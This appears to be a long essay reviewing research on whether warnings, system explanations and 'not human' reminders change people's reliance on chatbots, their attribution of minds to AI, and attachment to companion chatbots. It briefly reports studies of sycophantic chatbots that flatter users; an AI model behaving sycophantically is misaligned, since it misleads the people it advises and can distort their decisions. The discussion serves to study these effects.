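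They also suggest that labels may make people rely on AI more by giving them a false sense of understanding, and cite Puppart and Aru in support. But in that study, the Estonian students who read the lesson relied on ChatGPT less than the control group, so it is poor evidence.

Even a sycophantic chatbot can give useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices more alike on average and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on similarity. Sycophancy may do more damage elsewhere, for instance in politics, according to the study's conclusion. But if a warning made people ignore everything a sycophantic chatbot told them, they would also lose some good advice.

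### Warnings about particular errors

A warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it includes information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 20 percent of its answers wrong overall. A third of the questions are about medicine doses, where it is wrong half the time, and on the rest it is wrong 5 percent of the time. Under the cost-benefit rule and the example figures from the section on checking, a user who knows only the overall rate should spend up to 24 seconds checking any answer. A user who knows the separate rates should spend up to a minute checking an answer about doses and up to six seconds checking any other answer.

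Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. By contrast, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately across three kinds of task. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced their overreliance.

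A lesson can also teach people which questions to ask. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions on Australian adults without a university education. Both lowered people's intention to ask it riskier questions, from about 3.1 out of 5 to 2.4 with the animation and 2.7 with the images, and neither changed their intention to ask safer ones. People don't always do what they intend, but their intentions here changed selectively, which did not happen with the Estonian lesson.

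*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific warning on 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw neither, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

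The benchmark figure describes the system in general, while the traffic light applies to one answer at a time. The physicians saw both or neither, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is also in effect a second opinion. Physicians who simply trusted it would have done better whenever the other three models were right, without becoming better at judging ChatGPT's advice.

This research still has large gaps. All 18 studies in the table in Blanchard and colleagues' review examined reliance, but only six examined whether people checked the answers and only two whether they doubted them. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. No study compared how closely people scrutinized answers on riskier and safer topics in the same experiment.

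Companies have reasons to prefer general warnings, which are easy to add and don't draw attention to the product's specific weaknesses. But these warnings may not protect them much in court. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Specific warnings also go out of date. In October 2024, the Estonian lesson listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses, which was fair at the time. Language models have since become very good at mathematics, so a student who remembers the lesson may now distrust them in one of their strongest subjects.

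## Whether explaining the machinery reduces the attribution of a mind

The Estonian students who read that ChatGPT repeatedly predicts the next word accepted fewer of its solutions. Their choices showed how much they relied on it, but not whether they still thought it understood or felt anything. Adults given this kind of explanation barely changed their beliefs about the model's mind, even though a word predictor doesn't sound like something with feelings. Telling children outright that a robot has no feelings, however, greatly changed what they said about it.

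### Why people see minds in machines

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, in *On Seeing Human* (2007), traced anthropomorphism to three causes. People know far more about humans than about any machine, so they think of human motives first when something talks to them. They also want to understand and predict what is around them. A driver whose car won't start on cold mornings may decide that it is stubborn, which helps her predict what it will do tomorrow. Finally, people who lack human company look for it in nonhuman things.

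Explaining the machinery should mainly satisfy a user's wish to predict what a chatbot will do. A user who knows that it picks each word from a list of likely ones can see why it answered the same question in two different ways without supposing that it changed its mind. The explanation may also give her some knowledge of machines to draw on. But it doesn't relieve loneliness, so on this theory it should work least well on people who use a chatbot for company.

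Nass and Moon, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), give a reason to expect explanations to have even less effect. They argued that people treat computers socially out of habit, while denying that they do. In one experiment they discuss, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, though hardly anyone would say that a computer has feelings to hurt. If they are right, explaining how a computer works should not stop this behaviour, because the behaviour does not depend on a false belief that the explanation could correct.

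A person's considered belief about whether a program has feelings can differ from their automatic impression, during a conversation, that somebody is there. Similarly, in a well-known optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. According to a systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack*, users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them.

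Some attributions of a mind are just a convenient way of talking. A chess player who says that the program "wants my queen" is predicting its next move, which she couldn't do from its circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It stays useful however well she understands the machinery, so we shouldn't expect an explanation to stop her talking this way, or consider the explanation a failure if it doesn't.

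Questionnaires about minds don't all measure the same thing either. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) combined six studies in which 967 people watched or met a humanoid robot. Participants rated the extent of its various mental capacities and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. People who credited the robot with more feeling were moderately more likely to say yes. Ratings of its ability to perceive and act were at most weakly linked to the answer, and ratings of its social and moral abilities had no significant link. A person can therefore rate a machine highly on several mental capacities and still deny that it has a mind. Koban and Banks also suggest that the denials in early studies may partly reflect embarrassment, because people realised they had just been polite to a very crude computer.

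### A five-minute video about word prediction

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested a system explanation on 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. A fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

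The machine video explained next-word prediction. For example, a model continuing "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one of the most likely, such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses and gave tips on writing requests. The narrator of the companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

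| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised people's ratings, even when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the narrator mentioned. The machine video did not lower ratings. People who saw no video gave an average rating of 2.44, and the published averages imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool videos together. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the no-video average alone has a 95 percent interval from 2.28 to 2.59.

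Watching any video made people surer of their ratings (4.95 out of 7, against 4.47 without a video). Their ratings can't have become more accurate in every group, because viewers of the companion video credited the models with more of a mind than the other viewers did. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98, against 4.48). If explaining a program made its magic crumble, as Weizenbaum claimed, we would expect the opposite.

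This is weaker evidence against explanation than it looks. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, because they averaged 1.62 in the other three groups on a scale that starts at 1. Most people already denied that language models have feelings, so an average over everyone is a poor measure of the few who didn't. Ratings of cognitive capacities were much higher, but those capacities included "doing computations" and "remembering things". Computer programs can do computations, so an accurate explanation shouldn't lower that rating.

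The machine video also made a mind easier to imagine in one respect. To explain the attention technique, the narrator asked viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, suggested that they had "paid attention" to certain words, and told them that attention in language models works similarly. This teaches the idea well, but it explains the machine by comparing it with the viewer's own mind, and Epley and colleagues put that habit first among the causes of anthropomorphism.

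### What the videos did to reliance

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 other people, and the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. Participants also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the invented assistant from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones contradicted themselves. In one self-contradictory answer, Theta told people that they could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

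The videos made no clear difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall:

- no video, 75.8 percent
- machine video, 75.1 percent
- tool video, 74.4 percent
- companion video, 76.6 percent

But people who had seen the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 87 percent of Theta's consistent answers and 57 percent of its contradictory ones, compared with 85 and 62 percent across all four groups.

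This is a sensible change, although it could not make people more accurate in this experiment, where half the contradictory answers were right. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is usually better evidence of a mistake than it was here. The narrator had not warned anyone about contradictions. Perhaps people who picture a program adding one word at a time readily believe that it has written two incompatible sentences. People who picture a knowledgeable helper may instead look for a way to make both true, as Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users did. The explanation changed how people used the answers but did not measurably lower the mental capacities they attributed to the model.

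Using a faulty assistant may lower those ratings more than hearing how it works. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already answered Theta's questions rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. The gap was similar among people who saw the tool video (4.79 and 5.33). But this analysis was exploratory, and the four groups showed no clear difference overall.

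### Telling children that a robot feels nothing

Children start out attributing more of a mind to machines than adults do, so an explanation can change more. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. It told them a story, danced, and acted out sports for them to guess. An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times.

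The experimenter chatted with half the children about things like fairy tales and football, and explained to the other half what the robot lacked. When Nao asked for a child's favourite colour, for example, she said that machines don't like or dislike anything. After the story, she told the child that the story had already been in Nao's computer and that Nao can't really hold a conversation. She also turned the robot round, and it went on talking with its back to the child. Nao said exactly the same things to both groups.

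| What children rated, from 1 to 5 | Heard what the robot lacks | Heard unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and has feelings | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust in Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The drop in the first row is about three times the typical spread of the children's answers. But the experimenter had told the children that robots can't think on their own and can't be happy or sad, and the questionnaire then asked whether Nao can think for itself and can be happy and angry. A child who just remembered the lesson would give low ratings. Van Straten and colleagues saw this problem and included a second scale, with questions such as whether Nao is a kind of person. Ratings on that scale also fell a long way, from 3.53 to 2.22.

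The feeling of being with a person fell much less, by about 0.4 times the typical spread. Even after 14 reminders, the children on average still leaned towards agreeing that talking to Nao had felt like talking to a person. We would expect this if a lesson changes considered beliefs more than automatic impressions. The children also placed Nao on a nine-point scale from human to machine. The lesson moved their average from 5.0 to 6.0, which is still closer to the middle than to the machine end.

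Trust in Nao also fell, but this was the kind of trust people have in a friend, measured by questions about whether the robot was honest and could keep a secret. No question covered how often it would be right, so a child could lose some of this trust and still believe everything the robot said about dinosaurs.

### When the robot says it is only a machine

Closeness hardly changed in the 2020 experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a study from the same Amsterdam research school, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children did feel less close to the robot than the others, and they also trusted it less.

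The two results may not conflict. The published averages from the 2020 experiment are compatible with anything from a drop in closeness of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.1, so it could have missed a modest effect. The later experiment had nearly twice as many children.

Who gives the explanation may also matter. A child who hears from an adult that Nao has no feelings can still enjoy Nao's friendliness, which hasn't changed. When the robot itself explains that it has no feelings, it may seem less friendly. In 2020, Van Straten and colleagues chose to have the experimenter give the explanation, partly because a robot that describes its own lack of self-awareness seems self-aware. The later result suggests that the message works on children despite this apparent contradiction.

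According to the statistical analysis in *Transparent robots*, the children felt less close to the robot because they saw it as less human and less like themselves. That is plausible, but the researchers randomised only what the robot told the children, so a child who liked the robot less for some other reason might also have rated it as less human.

### Denying a mind and describing a mechanism

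Earlier researchers had explained robots' machinery to children with little success. In one study that van Straten and colleagues describe, children learned that a robot was a piece of technology and controlled it, but still felt companionship towards it. In another, children watched someone program a robot and still believed it had free will. In a third, children rated a robot's thoughts and emotions similarly whether an adult introduced it as a machine or as a friend.

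Van Straten and colleagues point out that children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind. Showing them how it was built therefore doesn't contradict their belief that it has a mind. The same reasoning applies to the adults who watched the machine video. The statement "it predicts the next word" does not obviously rule out intentions, whereas "it has no intentions" does so explicitly.

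In both sets of experiments, ratings changed when someone stated a conclusion about the machine's mind. They rose when the companion video's narrator said that language models understand people, and fell when the experimenter denied that Nao feels anything. The machine video left viewers to work out what word prediction implies about minds, and they apparently drew no conclusion that changed their ratings.

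If this is right, denial works because people take the speaker's word for it. Unlike explanation, it does not require them to understand anything, and it is only as accurate as the speaker. A company could use an equally confident narrator to persuade customers that a chatbot loves them.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of denial. The experimenter with Nao also described the machinery and demonstrated the robot's limits, and she did so throughout the conversation instead of once beforehand. The children differed from Chen's participants in age, in the kind of machine they met, and in how much of a mind they initially attributed to it. The earlier studies of children also used different question formats, some with group discussions and some with only two possible answers, which may have hidden small changes. A fairer test would show the same people the same explanation of one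 system and vary only whether it ends by stating that the system has no feelings.

### Explanations that put a mind in

The verbs in an explanation can also accidentally suggest that an AI has a mind. *Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2023) searched 3,533 research papers on explainable AI and found that researchers often describe models as considering things or making decisions, which is much the same language used by the people they want to correct.

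To see whether the wording matters, they had 199 people read one of five versions of a story about an AI model that manages potato fields. The model chooses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and people fall ill. In one version, the model "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution. In another, it takes in data and performs calculations, and the information about pollution influences its output. A third gives no explanation. (The other two, about a robot called Jarvis, repeated an earlier experiment.)

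Readers of the version with mental verbs rated the model as more aware of the harm than readers who got no explanation, by 0.84 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.41 to 1.28). The mechanical wording did not lower ratings of awareness. If anything, they were slightly higher than with no explanation, by 0.23 (interval −0.20 to 0.67). The pattern was the same in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

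But the two wordings describe slightly different events. Readers of the story in which the model "considers" the pollution learn that the model took the pollution into account, so those who then rate it as aware may just be reflecting what the story says.

Hindennach and colleagues also conclude that mental verbs hide human responsibility. When people learned that the experts who built the model had known about the pollution, they tended to hold the model less responsible than before, except after reading the version with mental verbs. But the interval for this exception runs from −0.17 to 1.08, which includes zero, so the exception could be due to chance.

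In a much larger experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that such wording had little effect on people's opinions. The 815 participants received seven or eight pages of articles about AI. For 718 of them, these were neutral accounts of language models or recommendation systems, written in two versions. Both versions state that nobody understands the models, but one refers to "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the other to the mechanisms behind them.

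Hou and colleagues asked participants about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society, before and after they read the text. They compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, and were inconclusive on the other.

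The remaining 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading session can change opinions. Their opinions evidently depended more on what the articles claimed than on whether the articles said that models "thought".

The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether AI systems are aware or have feelings. Someone may come to think of a model as slightly more aware without changing her mind about whether it will replace teachers. Both teams also asked how responsible the AI was for a harm, and neither found a clear effect of wording on the answers, at least before Hindennach and colleagues mentioned the experts.

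### Changing how the model talks

If the way a chatbot talks creates the impression of a mind, its developers could change how it talks instead of explaining it afterwards. This should work better than a lesson against impressions that form automatically, because users don't have to remember anything or correct themselves mid-conversation.

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, collected ways to make chatbot answers less human-like. Some came from earlier papers, and others from 350 people who rewrote answers with that aim. The suggestions include removing the word "I", dropping apologies and friendly questions, replacing "think" and "know" with words such as "process" and "retrieve", and having the chatbot state that it is not human.

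The changes are hard to make. "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" implies that the system has a self, understands the user and is interested in her feelings. Removing those implications takes three separate edits, which together delete the whole reply. At least one reader found something human-like in about 80 percent of the 700 answers in the study, so a developer would have to do more than remove a few unusual phrases.

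Some of the edits also conflict. "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" denies one human quality, while the word "I" suggests another. Removing "I" could also do harm, because in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person expressions of doubt had a clearer benefit than impersonal ones.

Whether changing a system's wording reduces mind attribution is mostly unknown. Cheng and colleagues found that only five of the 11 earlier papers proposing such changes tested whether they made the system seem less human. Even a successful change would correct users' impressions of only that chatbot, while an explanation that worked could also help them with other chatbots.

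### Whether seeing a mind leads to overtrust

People often worry about mind attribution because they expect it to make users believe whatever a chatbot says. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming examined this link in 410 Americans in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 to 100, and then its capacity for 20 other mental states. About 43 percent gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and half gave it 6 or less.

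They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was about as accurate as people's own answers (62.5 percent right, against 62.7). When the advice differed from their answer, people switched to it 58 percent of the time.

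People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious switched to its advice slightly less often (r = −0.10). The data were strong evidence against a positive link but inconclusive about a small negative one. The same people reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (r = 0.25), so a study that used only questionnaires would have seemed to confirm the worry that seeing a mind in ChatGPT leads to reliance.

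The other 20 ratings help explain this. Ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence followed its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience followed it a little less often. Perhaps they considered an emotional adviser less reliable on population figures.

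Believing that ChatGPT knows things and reasons well is close to believing that it will be right, so much of what looks like an effect of mind attribution on reliance may be ordinary overtrust, measured with different questions. An explanation that convinced everyone that ChatGPT has no feelings would probably not reduce overreliance on its factual claims, and people who stopped thinking of it as emotional might even follow its advice more.

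These correlations can't show what would happen if an explanation changed people's ratings. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, but they may differ from other users in many ways. The advice was right in only about half of the disagreements, so following it more often made people neither better nor worse off.

Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random, which makes their experiments a useful check. Their companion video led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but they agreed with Theta about as often as people who saw no video. In the first experiment, people who watched the companion video trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 out of 7, against 4.77). But the companion video also raised ratings of cognitive capacities, which on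 Colombatto and colleagues' account should have made people rely on Theta more. Either the rise was too small to matter or intelligence ratings don't cause reliance.

Both tasks involved plain facts. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing an AI can feel emotions may matter more when people want advice on relationships or mental health. The Dutch children trusted Nao less with their secrets after learning that it had no feelings, which is at least consistent with this suggestion.

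### Brains have mechanisms too

Lowering people's belief in a machine's mind is a correction only if the explanation gives them a good reason to change that belief. A description of the machinery doesn't by itself show that a language model has no mind. The usual argument is that the model merely calculates which word is likely to come next, but the same reasoning would imply that people have no minds, because a brain is a great many cells that each merely fire when the signals reaching them are strong enough. The argument needs the further premise that calculating the next word can't produce a mind although firing brain cells can.

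Some philosophers reject that premise. They hold that a mind depends on how a process is organised rather than what it is made of, so a program could in principle have a mind. They can also point out that a model may need to do something much like working out a proof to predict its next line reliably.

Others accept the premise because they think a mind requires a living body or a particular physical structure. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, for instance, stresses that chatbots lack a body, emotional grounding and "any known substrate for phenomenal experience". On this view, describing the machinery matters because it shows that chatbots lack something essential to a mind, but whether it is essential still has to be argued.

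There is a more modest argument from mechanism, which seems to me much the strongest

When a person says that she is in pain, the best explanation is usually that she is. But a model's training on human writing explains why it produces the same sentence, whether or not it feels anything. This removes the main reason most people have for thinking that the model has feelings, though it doesn't prove that it has none.

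People usually attribute a mind to a chatbot because of the way it talks. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates whether a system is conscious from why people think it is, and cites a survey on the second question. In the survey, how conscious a chatbot seemed depended less on how much it appeared to know than on whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion. Human writing is full of both, so a model that learned from it would produce them whether or not it was conscious. If developers trained a chatbot to say that it has no feelings, its denial is no better evidence than another chatbot's claim to have them.

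People who know how a model works can still attribute a mind to it. In 2022 a Google engineer announced that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, was sentient, citing how it discussed emotions and self-awareness. The engineer had far more technical knowledge than a five-minute video can give. Google rejected the claim.

Van Straten and colleagues acknowledge that whether seeing a robot as human-like is a mistake depends partly on what one assumes robots are, and that the right thing to tell children may change as robots change. Few people would dispute "Nao doesn't feel anything" about a robot that could only recite prepared sentences. The same claim about a current language model may well be true, but an explanation of word prediction can't establish it.

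Researchers could test the modest argument without settling that dispute. One group would talk to a chatbot that claims to have feelings, and another would talk to the same chatbot instructed to deny having them. Half of each group would first learn how training on human writing produces both kinds of statement. If the explanation works, the people who received it should rate the chatbot's mind more similarly across the two versions than the people who didn't, whether their ratings are high or low.

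## Whether knowing that a chatbot is a machine reduces attachment to it

Someone can accept that her companion chatbot has no feelings and still look forward to talking to it every evening. New York and California nevertheless require companies to remind some users that their companion is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes the thinking behind such laws, which is that people should feel less close to a chatbot, and depend on it less, if they remember what it is. On this view, people become attached because they are mistaken about what the chatbot is.

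No published trial seems to have tested whether reminding companion chatbot users that they are talking to a machine changes their attachment over time, compared with users who get no reminder. Researchers have instead tested the effect of an AI label in a first conversation, and have asked attached users what they believe about the chatbot.

### What the laws require

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) contains a one-sentence rule that covers every user of an AI companion, while the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) mostly protects minors.

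| User | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | A notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues | A notice only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human |
| Minor | The same | If the company knows the user is a minor, a statement that the chatbot is AI, and a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |

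An earlier version of the California bill would have required reminders to all users that the chatbot is a machine, at the start and every three hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*. Under the version that passed, an adult who opens an app that openly sells AI companions will probably never see a reminder.

The New York notice must say that the user "is not communicating with a human". *Ask the expert*, a Michigan State University interview (Higley, 2026), says the notice must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the published section of the law contains no such requirement. The two statements correct different beliefs. A user who thinks her companion is software that loves her can agree with the first and reject the second.

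Besides the reminders, both states require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Another New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. The ban would change the product itself and wouldn't depend on what users believe about it.

### What an AI label does in a first conversation

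In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested whether a message makes people feel less "heard" when they think an AI wrote it. Participants received a message from either an AI or a person, and the researchers varied what they told them about its source. According to USC (2024), messages from the AI made people feel more heard, but believing that an AI had written a message made them feel less heard. The two effects were about the same size. The second was weaker in people who felt positively about AI.

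Larger studies have also found that the label has an effect. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine studies with over 6,000 people. Participants found the same kind of AI-written message more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought it came from a human.

Feeling heard by one message is much less than attachment. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, came somewhat closer to studying attachment by using a 15-minute exchange designed to make strangers feel close. In the part of the research that tested labels, 334 students answered eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answers to the same questions. These had been written in advance, some by people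 and some by a language model playing fictional students. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers.

Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely overlapping to almost merged. The paper reports the final ratings and how much they rose during the exchange, so subtracting the rise from the final rating gives a rough starting rating.

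| What participants heard about the partner | Before the personal questions | Afterwards | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.96 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| AI | 2.69 | 3.72 | 1.03 |

The final gap of 0.45 is about a quarter of the typical spread in people's ratings. More than half of it existed before the personal questions began. After that, people who thought they were talking to an AI grew closer to it about 85 percent as fast as the others did, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the label mainly made people feel less close at the start. A 15-minute exchange can't show whether the same is true over months, but if it were, the label would matter less and less.

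Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, found no significant effect of labeling. Their 307 participants read ten answers from a possible partner's dating profile, all written by a language model, and felt about as close to a partner labeled human as to one labeled AI. An effect as small as the one in the student experiment could have gone undetected in a sample of this size.

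A label can affect people even if they don't believe it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, so they were more open with Sam only in some ways. The sample was small, so the experiment needs repeating.

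These experiments are better evidence about a first disclosure than about reminders. Their AI label replaced a claim that the partner was human, whereas a Replika user has chosen an AI companion, so a reminder would not replace any such claim. The closest test of a reminder is probably the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" in the sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The banner changed nothing they measured, though that was also a single conversation.

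### The case against reminders

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminders may not work and may do harm. Their case has four premises:

1. People who are attached to chatbots already know that they are not human.
2. People confide in chatbots partly because they are not human.
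3. Confiding deepens attachment.
4. A reminder may distress someone who has nobody else.

The first premise rests on what users say about themselves. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo had earlier studied users of the companion app Replika in *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022). In a radio interview, *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius says these users formed long friendships and romances with the app "fully aware of its status". *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) similarly describes users who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was sentient.

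This shows that people can be attached to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine, but it doesn't show that the knowledge makes no difference. Anyone put off by that knowledge would never have become attached, so a study of attached users would miss them. In the student experiment, where the researchers decided what each participant was told, the AI label did reduce closeness a little.

Campos-Castillo supports the second premise by arguing that people don't expect a machine to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. The experiments on labels don't support the premise. People wrote more to "Sam" than to "Chatbot D12". The students wrote slightly less to a partner they thought was an AI (182 words, against 198) and used the same proportion of words about themselves, their feelings and their social lives. But nobody in these experiments had much to hide. A man who has hidden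 a debt from his wife may well tell a chatbot before he tells a friend, and asking him about his favourite memory wouldn't show whether he would.

Decades of research on human relationships support the third premise, on which the students' exercise is based. PsyPost also reports an experiment in which a chatbot's deeper questions led people to share personal details, and sharing them led people to see the chatbot as more responsive. But the student experiment supports a slightly different claim from the one the argument needs. Students felt closer to partners who revealed more about themselves (r = 0.24). The link between closeness and how much the students themselves revealed was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.12, p = .14).

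Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that a reminder increases attachment. A user who knows that her companion isn't human already has that reason to confide in it, so a reminder could increase her attachment only by bringing the fact to mind. But that might just as well make the companion's sympathy feel hollow, as the label did in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't have evidence on which effect would be larger, and I doubt that anyone does.

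The fourth premise rests partly on interviews and partly on inference. Some users feel sad that what comforts them is artificial, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt like having no one else. The inference is that a notice every three hours would bring this thought back. That fear is reasonable, but this participant evidently had the thought without a notice, and nobody has measured how much sadness a notice adds.

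The most serious worry is that a reminder could lead someone to suicidal thoughts, in the hope of joining the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo mentions the final message of a young person who expressed this wish. Laestadius notes that some Replika users reported feeling suicidal when the chatbot began to behave erratically. As far as these accounts show, neither case involved a reminder. A sudden change in a companion's behavior is also a much bigger shock than a line of text above the chat, although the difference would be smaller if the companion had to break character to give the reminder itself. The worry is a good reason to test reminders carefully, but it is not evidence that they cause suicidal thoughts.

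Laestadius and Campos-Castillo claim only that reminders "may" backfire. They want researchers to study when to send reminders and when to withhold them, for example while a lonely user is looking for support. Laestadius told Kokal that such research is difficult because the most important people to study are in emotional crisis, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and it is hard to get an ethics committee to approve such a study. The companies have the data but would have to share it.

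Differences between state laws may let researchers study this without putting anyone in an experiment. Adults in New York should now see reminders that a chatbot is a machine, but companies mostly don't have to show them to adults in California. If companies follow each state's minimum instead of showing everyone the same notice, researchers could compare how attachment changes in the two states.

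### How attachment can survive a true belief

If attached users know that a chatbot is a machine, their attachment must have some explanation other than a mistake about what it is. One suggestion is make-believe. The philosopher Tom Roberts argues in "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (2026) that people who talk to a chatbot often imagine that it has thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a novel. Neuroscience News summarises the paper in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*.

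Readers cry over novels that are labeled as fiction. A reminder that a companion chatbot isn't human would be much like that label. It might spoil the mood, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief, because users would already know they were talking to a machine.

Roberts also points out that chatbots differ from older fiction because the user helps to write the story and appears in it, and the character can talk about today's news. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can also tell the user that she made the right decision in her own life, such as walking out on her sister. These differences may make the pretence harder to keep apart from real life.

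A second explanation needs no pretence. The comfort is real, whoever or whatever gives it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which people benefited from 25 minutes of emotional disclosure whether they believed they were talking to an AI or to a human. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and Pentina that distressed people without company become attached to an AI when its replies seem to offer support, encouragement and security. A small child can be attached to a blanket in this way without any theory about what the blanket feels. (Weizenbaum's secretary may have wanted nothing more from ELIZA than a place to put her thoughts.)

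However, the comfort depends partly on beliefs. Labels affect it, and the same words comfort people less when they think no human meant them. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine could therefore reduce attachment, but only by making the chatbot less comforting, which is a questionable aim if the user has no other source of comfort.

### Grief when a companion changes

Roberts's account also has to be consistent with how people react to losing a companion chatbot. He says users have few qualms about rebooting a chatbot, wiping its memory or switching it off, because they know that little is at stake morally. The Neuroscience News summary makes the stronger claim that this feels no different from closing a book.

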